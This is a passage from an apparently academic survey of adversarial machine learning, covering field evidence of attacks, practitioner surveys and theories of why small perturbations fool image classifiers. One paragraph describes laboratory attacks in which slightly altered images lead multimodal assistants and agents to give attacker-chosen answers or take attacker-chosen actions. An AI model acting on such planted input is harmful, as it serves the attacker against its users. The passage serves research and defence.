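Few research papers report such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Their poster quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos as saying that the expensive part is the engineering, not optimising an adversarial example, because an attacker needs a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

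They conclude that a defence is worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. The usual practice, by contrast, is to test a defence against someone who knows everything about it. The two approaches suit different purposes. A company may reasonably block the attacks it sees this month, but if those attacks stop, that doesn't show how well the defence will hold up once attackers have studied it.

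*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that detect intruders on computer networks. Attackers can't normally see such a model's gradients, and its operators don't let outsiders query it. The features it measures also depend on one another, so an attacker can't set each one freely. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who state that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds no new field data, so that statement still rests on the 2022 search.

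### What practitioners report

Companies see attacks that outsiders don't. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one they spoke to a developer of machine learning models and to someone responsible for security, and asked which attacks on a list would affect the organisation most.

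Ten of the 28 organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world, possibly because none of the organisations made cars or drones. The published counts add up to 29, but an error of one would not bring adversarial examples near the top. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

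The respondents were describing their worries rather than attacks they had experienced, and they often knew little about the subject. Only five of the 28 organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their models at the time. A low ranking for adversarial examples could mean that they are rare, or that few organisations would recognise one.

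For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners recruited through the researchers' contacts and online communities. Of these, 24 said that someone had circumvented an AI system or workflow of theirs. The team asked them for a short description of what had happened.

| What the 24 described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
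| Poisoning of training data | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as botnets | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

In one of the three evasion cases, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out by trial and error what worked. In the other two, self-driving vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. That leaves one clear case of deliberate evasion among 139 people. In an equally low-tech poisoning case, workers who felt threatened by automation delayed or sabotaged their work labeling training data.

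The survey can't give a rate for the industry, because the sample was not random and more than a third of the descriptions were unusable. One person approached declined to take part, citing confidentiality. The survey is useful for the kinds of attack that participants described. In answer to a different question, another participant said they had seen users test comments to learn what would trigger an abuse filter, then share the results with one another. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews with practitioners, similarly found "semi-automated fraud" against systems in use.

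Practitioners who thought evasion irrelevant to their own work mostly gave practical reasons. Eleven said that an attacker couldn't access the data the model receives, ten that the attack didn't fit their use of the model, and seven that nobody would have a motive. More recent work looks at how companies use AI and what their staff know. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) compares the six most studied attacks with actual practice, in which a model is usually one part of a longer pipeline. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) uses interviews to test whether people's concern depends on their background, and whether time and money affect the precautions they take. The answers to these questions would not tell us how often attacks occur.

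People fooled the hot dog app "Not Hotdog" by trial and error, which takes no training. Some of the pictures that Gilmer and colleagues found were jokes, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These examples don't show how often the app fails, because people post the pictures that fooled it. But an attacker who can try many times can also pick whichever attempt works best.

### Cases where a small change helps

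In some settings, the person altering an input has good reason to change it as little as possible. The table lists the strongest candidates.

| Case | Must the change be invisible? | Where people have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with misspelt words | No, but the text must stay readable | In the field |
| Banned or copyrighted material uploaded to a website | No, if viewers still get the content | In the field, with large and obvious changes |
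| Advertisements altered to pass a visual ad blocker | No, but it helps | In the laboratory |
| Artists' pictures altered against model training | No, but visible damage spoils the picture | Artists use the tools, but their effect on commercial models is hard to observe |
| Images altered to mislead multimodal assistants and agents | Only if someone is watching who would step in | In the laboratory |

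Misspelt spam is the clearest example of a small change in deployed systems. Spammers alter a few letters in the words that a filter associates with spam. The changes are plainly visible, but readers still understand the words. Gilmer and colleagues praise Sculley, Wachman and Brodley for starting from this observed habit and building a filter to resist it. Spammers who send images compose them from scratch, so they don't need to limit themselves to small changes.

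Upload matching is the task of recognising known material when someone posts it again. One example is the pirate streaming a boxing match, discussed earlier. Gilmer and colleagues also cite a news report about people who hid films inside 360-degree videos to get them past YouTube's copyright detection. Someone who posts private pictures to harass a person is similarly free to alter them, since the pictures must clearly show that person but needn't match the originals closely. A faint perturbation would preserve more of the quality, but the attackers described here succeeded without one.

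Ad blocking, as explained earlier, fits the norm-ball threat model better than either of these. But it was Tramèr and colleagues who altered the advertisements, so their success shows that the attack is practical, not that any advertising network has used it. An advertiser can also evade a blocker by changing how the page is built or paying for advertisements that look like ordinary posts, so whether a perturbation is worth the trouble depends on how well those methods work.

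Artists use perturbations defensively, to protect their work from image generators. Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago, alter a picture slightly before the artist posts it. Glaze is meant to stop a generator from learning the artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to teach it false associations between words and pictures. Here the change does have to be small, because an artist won't post a picture that looks damaged. But both tools target a model's training, so a classifier's robust accuracy on inputs it receives after training is little evidence of whether they work.

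The artist also has to act first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method before the defender builds a model. Here, the company training the generator has that advantage. It can collect the altered pictures, study them and try to remove the changes, while the artist can't recall copies that are already online.

Multimodal assistants read images as well as text, and agents built on them can act on what they read. In laboratory tests, researchers have used slightly altered images to make such systems give answers or take actions that an attacker chose. An invisible change helps the attacker if the user is looking at the same image and would stop the system. If an agent works through web pages on its own, nobody may be looking, and the attacker can use something more obvious. Small perturbations still deserve attention in this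 setting because anyone can download an open-weight model and practise on it in private, as they can with an ad blocker. The 2022 search of the AI Incident Database can't show whether attackers do this now, because it predates the wide use of these assistants.

### Attacks that leave no record

An attack that succeeds completely may never enter any of these sources. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every security filter at five companies over ten months. Recipients had recognised and reported these messages, so the collection lacks the ones that recipients believed, which an attacker would consider the best.

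Even when people notice a failure, they may not be able to explain it. As the two reports about self-driving vehicles show, a deliberate perturbation and an ordinary error can produce the same wrong label. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on machine learning, and proposed a public catalogue of them modelled on the one that the research organisation MITRE keeps for conventional attacks. MITRE has since published such a catalogue, called ATLAS. Its entries give engineers names for what they see and show that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how common the attacks are.

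Attackers may also change their methods. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues already noted free software for testing models against adversarial examples, which attackers can use too. If vendors train their detectors to recognise blurred and missing logos, those simple tricks will stop working, and gradient-based perturbations may become the next easiest option. Two researchers who worked on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* have tried to track such changes. According to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, in a 2023 talk they listed eleven tactics that phishers use and measured how far phishers had automated the creation of attacks. The team has also called for forensic methods to establish whether someone used an algorithm to create a suspicious input.

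## Theories of why small perturbations cause errors

According to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Szegedy and colleagues at first suspected that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets", regions that ordinary images almost never reach. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Later explanations include the design of networks, the shape of the data, and a shortage of data or parameters.

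### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and answers according to the sign of the total, called the score. An attacker with an l_infinity budget of ε does most damage by moving every value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

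$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The budget for each value stays the same as n grows, but the total effect grows in proportion to n.

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and an attacker can change each input value by up to 8/255. If the attacker changes every value by the full amount and chooses each sign to lower the score, the score falls by about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3072, or about 55. An image with a score of 0.5 is therefore practically immune to random changes of this size, but the chosen signs take its score to −0.46.

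This explains why random noise does little harm and why a single gradient step is often enough for an attack. It also predicts that very simple models should be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the direction set by the weights. Training on random noise should help little, since noise rarely lines up with the weights. When they added random noise of the same size to every pixel during training, a network still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

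Many parts of a neural network are close to linear, although the network as a whole is not. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Designers like such units because they make networks easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attribute the errors partly to the architecture. They also blame ordinary training. A deep network, unlike a linear model, could in principle give a constant answer around each training image, but minimizing the usual loss doesn't require this.

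This argument is incomplete, because the score of an unaltered image is also a sum of n products and may also grow with n. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) objects that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension. In its toy problem, each image depends on only two numbers, and infinitely many lines separate the two classes perfectly, but some pass much closer to the images than others. For a linear classifier, the l_2 distance from an image to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly gives as a condition for small adversarial perturbations that the score be much smaller than the weight vector's length. The linear argument does not explain why training produces the small scores that an attacker exploits.

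For networks with random weights, there is now a proof that the boundary is close. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. They fix an input x of d values and draw the weights at random, as a developer does before training. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step then reverses the network's answer. For typical inputs, the length of the step is of the order of

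$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If every value in the input has size s, this distance is s, so the whole perturbation is about as long as a change of s to one value, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. They argue that essentially no smaller distance is possible.

The proof makes the linear argument precise by showing that the network behaves almost like a linear function near x. With high probability, the output at x has absolute value at most a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance 2a/C of x. The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long throughout that ball, so following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign.

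Earlier theorems had established similar results for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The new theorem requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and a depth that doesn't grow with the input size. More importantly, it covers only untrained networks, whose answers are meaningless, so a changed answer isn't yet an error. The theorem shows that these networks are fragile before training, but not how much of that fragility training could remove.

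### Ordinary errors in noise

Networks also make mistakes on images with heavy random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether adversarial examples are closer to the original images than we would expect from the rate of these mistakes.

Take an image the classifier gets right, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that it gets wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, its distance from the original is

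$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Whether a noisy copy of the input crosses the boundary depends only on the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of input values, n. For 1% of copies to cross, the boundary must be 2.33σ away, which is 0.23 if σ is 0.1. The length of the whole noise vector does grow with n and is about σ√n.

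| Input | Number of values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 24 |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 | 167 |

An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary can add only the part of the noise that points towards it. On the largest image, a change of length 0.23 spread evenly over all values alters each one by about 0.15 of a grey level. So if a network makes even occasional errors under visible noise, we should expect it to make errors under invisible perturbations too. The same formula gives the certified radius in randomised smoothing, where the worst-case classifier also has a flat boundary.

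If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how sets expand under the normal distribution, implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within the distance d of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The theorem does not cover the clean photograph at the centre. For that photograph, the formula depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which only experiments can establish.

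Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network failed on 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary, but the fit is only approximate for individual images. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

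If errors in noise and errors under small perturbations have the same source, reducing one should reduce the other. Adversarial training improved accuracy in noise, and training on noisy images gave moderate protection against small perturbations. Several published defences that had only hidden their gradients from attackers did no better in noise than an undefended network. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception because it resisted small perturbations but was no more accurate in noise. Ford and colleagues say this network breaks their assumption of a nearly flat decision boundary.

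This account doesn't explain why networks make errors on noisy images in the first place. Training on noise doesn't eliminate these errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. This failure to generalise suggests that the errors come from what the network learns from a limited training set rather than from some strange property of its decision boundary.

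More recent measurements mostly support the idea of a nearby, fairly regular boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually close in the directions between them too. Neither isolated pockets nor a few sharp spikes in the boundary would produce this pattern.

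Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further away and made it flatter. This counts against a simple version of the linear explanation, in which more nonlinearity would fix the problem. However, a network can have a flat boundary and still be nonlinear elsewhere. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the boundary much more than the architecture did. Their main comparison covers only two related architectures, so the evidence that training matters is stronger than the evidence that architecture doesn't.

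### Geometry in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues at Google Brain (2018) tried to explain nearby errors from the shape of the data alone. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* introduced the two-spheres task, with radii of 1 and 1.3, that Jacobsen and colleagues later used to show invariance errors. Everything about this dataset is known exactly, including the correct answer for every point.

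"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network was trained on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions and made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Yet projected gradient descent (PGD), confined to the surface of the inner sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on that sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors are possible data points, so adversarial examples don't have to lie outside the data distribution.

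To see why errors are so close, pick any direction as "up". The height of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so in high dimensions nearly all points lie close to the equator. Suppose that the classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and that all its errors form a cap around the north pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must reach down to a height of 2.33/√n, which is only 0.10 when n = 500. A typical point near the equator is then about that far from an error. An isoperimetric theorem shows that a cap keeps errors further from the average point than any other region of the same area. For an error rate of μ, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most of the order of

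$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 500 dimensions, for example, doubling that distance would require the error rate to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the errors of 60 networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data. The nearest errors were about as far away as the limit allows, even for a network with 29 million parameters. Making such a network much more robust on this dataset therefore requires reducing its ordinary errors.

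But the geometry doesn't force a network to make errors. One of the three designs computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates, so its boundary is an ellipsoid that the researchers could examine exactly. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. The network found a perfect solution when it had an unlimited supply of training points, but with one million points, most of its weights ended up outside that range. It still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, because the deviations average out over the 500 terms. An attacker can cause an error by concentrating the input on a coordinate with a wrong weight. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another learning method, based on distances between data points, that gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the two spheres.

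The theorem fits real images less well. MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, whereas a sphere extends equally in all of them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the nearest error. An ordinary convolutional network got only 0.7% of digits wrong, but the average distance to its nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network with a similar error rate to be roughly five times as robust.

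Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result for images, which they represent as points in a cube with values from 0 to 1. They assume that the classifier gives every point a label and that no class is too concentrated. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to images spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns that class at most half of the cube, then a random image from it is either misclassified or within an l_2 distance ε of a different answer, with a probability of at least

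$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If the images of a class were pure random noise, U would be 1, and 99.97% of them would lie within a distance of 1 of an image that the classifier labels differently. That distance would be a tiny perturbation for CIFAR-10-sized images, whose cube measures 55 from corner to corner.

The guarantee weakens quickly for less scattered classes. If a class spreads evenly over a cube half as wide in each of the 3,072 directions, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. With perturbations a third that size, Sharif and colleagues misled many people about what a photograph showed. The theorem covers any change of answer, even when the image's content has changed and the new answer is correct, so at such distances it may not describe errors. For l_infinity budgets, the guarantee on the cube is weaker still. Shafahi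 and colleagues show that this comes largely from the cube itself rather than their method of proof.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether having more pixels makes networks easier to fool, by enlarging MNIST digits so that each pixel became a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width of the digits doubles the l_2 perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the relative difficulty stays the same. Adversarially trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts, but ordinary networks became easier to fool on the larger digits, which suggests a weakness in training. CIFAR-10 photographs have slightly fewer values than digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the greater variety of images within each class.

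They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the budget, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, takes a similar view of the results for spheres. It describes them as a warning about geometry, but geometry alone, in its view, probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

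### How much data robustness takes

The network with 500 weights became perfect when it had enough data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out how much extra data robustness can require in a simple case. There are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each input consists of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}, \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt d$$

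The entries of θ are about 1 in size. The noise in each number is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). With that much noise, the class is hard to predict from any single number, but all d together are enough to predict it accurately. A learner can take one labelled example (x, y), use yx as the weights of a linear classifier, and classify at least 99% of new inputs correctly.

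Small aligned changes ruin this classifier. On a new input, the correct class contributes about d to the score. The weights are mostly noise, with a typical size of σ, so an attacker with an l_infinity budget of ε can take away roughly εdσ. By averaging n examples, the learner shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√n. To keep the attacker's effect below d, the learner needs

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma}{\sqrt n} < 1, \qquad \text{so } n \text{ must grow like } \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

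Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, whatever model it uses. For a fixed budget, robust learning takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. With 3,072 values, √d is about 55. Enough data does produce a robust classifier here, so the vulnerability isn't inherent in the two classes. The proof uses one perturbation per class, so the same perturbation should fool many classifiers, as researchers have found in practice.

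How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1, with a slight bias that depends on the class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each value to the nearer of the two, rounding removes any small perturbation, and one example is again enough. MNIST is close to this case, and adding a rounding step gave MNIST networks almost the best robustness then known against perturbations of up to 0.1. Success on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

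On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the perturbed training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, which was the best published figure at the time. Its clean accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training data well before robust accuracy did. Both results fit the theory, though neither shows how much data would be enough.

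### How large a smooth network has to be

Another possible shortage is of parameters. As with the Lipschitz certificates, a network is robust if it separates its classes by a wide margin and has a small Lipschitz constant L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how many parameters a network needs in order to fit its training data with a small constant. If it has p parameters and fits n noisy examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

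$$L \ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but according to this bound, a fit with a moderate Lipschitz constant needs about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. On a sphere or a similar distribution, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The chance that one particular function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension. A family of N functions has at most N times that chance, so log N must be at least about nd/L² before any of them is likely to fit. Networks with p parameters act like a family with log N of about p, so p must also be at least about nd/L². This bound is close to the best possible when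 L is moderate, because a function that stores every training example and puts a smooth bump around each one needs only n(d + 1) numbers.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their bound with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. They guess that the images' effective dimension, the number of directions in which they vary, is between 15 and 150. With 60,000 training digits, the bound then suggests between one and ten million parameters. By similar reasoning, they estimate that a robust ImageNet network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the 100 million to one billion that robust networks had at the time.

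They call these estimates highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. They cite a measured dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to around 560 million parameters, within the range already in use. The Lipschitz networks of 2026, with up to two billion parameters, became more accurate as they grew, as the bound would lead us to expect. But most kinds of network improve with size, so this is weak support for the bound's explanation.

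The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so a large network may still be fragile. Mangal and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not ensure robustness. The proof requires label noise, because without it a small, smooth function might fit the data perfectly. A developer could also avoid the bound by stopping training before the network begins to fit the noise.

Later papers have changed the law's assumptions. The original proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of the data stay close to their average, and real images may not satisfy this. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound for any data within a bounded region, but the bound is only √(n/p), without the factor d that made the original result striking. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to common classification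 losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and examples that are not independent, among other cases. These results extend the law to more cases, but they don't give the effective dimension of real photographs.

### Whether robustness must reduce accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues suggested in 2018 that robustness may be inherently at odds with accuracy. This could happen, for example, if the label is +1 or −1 and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches it 90% of the time. There are also 400 faint features, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the faint features has the correct sign 97.7% of the time, so ordinary training will favour them. An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.2 can shift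 each faint feature's mean from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label, which lowers the sum's accuracy to 2.3%. No classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90% here, because the attacker can always remove the information in the faint features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 90%, but its clean accuracy is almost eight points lower than that of the sum. The faint features are called non-robust features, and experiments are needed to determine whether real networks use them.

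This seems to conflict with the geometric results, in which fewer errors accompany greater robustness. Ford and colleagues point out that both may be true. A hard limit could link robustness to accuracy while current networks are still far from that limit, as the MNIST comparison suggests. A network far from the limit can gain robustness even as it loses some accuracy on clean images.

In response to the trade-off claim, Yang and colleagues measured real datasets in 2020 and found that images of different classes are far apart relative to the usual perturbation budgets. Mangal and colleagues base their view that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on this finding, and add that a classifier with both could also be efficient to certify.

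The separation of collected images is weaker evidence than it looks, though. In the example with 400 faint features, two inputs will almost certainly differ by far more than 0.4 in at least one value, so any dataset someone could collect would look perfectly separated. The trade-off is still real in that example, because the underlying classes overlap. People provide better evidence that photographs are different, since they can usually recognize what a photograph shows as well after a change of 8/255 as before. If they are using information that a network could also learn, the loss of clean accuracy reflects the data, size and training methods of today's networks rather than a property of images. But the results of Schmidt and colleagues and of Bubeck and Sellke show why a robust and accurate classifier could exist and still require far more data or a much larger network.

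## Experiments on the features that models learn

In the example with 400 faint features, ordinary training favours patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse. Researchers have used small perturbations to test whether real networks also depend on such patterns. A perturbation too faint for people to notice can change some patterns in an image without changing the visible ones.

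### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0$$

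A robust feature still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation in the norm ball:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average becomes negative under attack. In the earlier example, an attacker can make each faint feature's average negative but can lower the strong feature's average only from 0.8 to 0.6. Ordinary training does not account for this difference, because the loss rewards any feature that helps on unmodified images.

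### Training on images that look mislabelled

In their central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to find a change of l_2 length at most 0.5 that made the network predict that class. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that still showed a dog might now be labelled "frog". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on only these relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

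One version of the experiment picked the target class at random. The other always used the next class in a fixed list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every cat "deer". Both versions were also run on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, with a perturbation budget of 3. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
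|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class, with that label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class, with that label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because 118 of the 203 original classes are kinds of dog.

The next-class version is the stricter test because everything a person can see in its training images points to the wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like from these images would label dogs as frogs and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network instead gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%. The training images labelled "frog" showed dogs, but they also contained faint patterns that the first network associated with frogs. The new network learned those patterns and found them again in real photographs of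 frogs.

The team repeated the experiment with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network, whose predictions seldom change under such small perturbations. This time the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%, so it had learned mainly from what people can see. The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with next-class targets.

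This is causal evidence because the researchers controlled the perturbations, and in the next-class version only the perturbations link the training images to the correct way of classifying new ones. They conclude that standard image datasets contain highly predictive patterns that people don't notice, and that ordinary networks use these patterns. On this view, some adversarial examples work because they contain real evidence for the wrong class, though a person wouldn't recognise it.

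### Removing the patterns from the training data

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the data should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Nobody has a list of these features to delete, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the activity in the last layer before that network's output. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to minimise

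$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

They gave the resulting image, x_r, the label of x. Any pattern that g does not use should still match the unrelated starting image, so it should not help predict the label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l_2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l_2 budget 0.5 |
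|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. Ordinary training therefore doesn't produce a fragile network from every dataset, and no single part of that training, such as the architecture, can fully explain the fragility. But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one used to build the data. The team traced part of this gap to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. Robust accuracy was 62.5% on unseen rebuilt images and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

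The team also ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a different loss, but these attacks lowered accuracy by at most two points. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later reported that networks trained on such data have only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an l_infinity budget. This doesn't necessarily contradict the original figures, which are for l_2, but it means that rebuilding the data can't replace adversarial training.

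### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently replicated the experiment with relabelled images. None of the commentators reported a failed replication, and their disagreements were mainly about what the results meant.

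A perturbation might slightly strengthen a visible pattern, and the new network might learn from that. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with ten provably robust linear features. A classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the randomly relabelled data, so part of the accuracy in the random version may come from robust features. After training on the next-class data, a classifier with the same features reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the next-class version.

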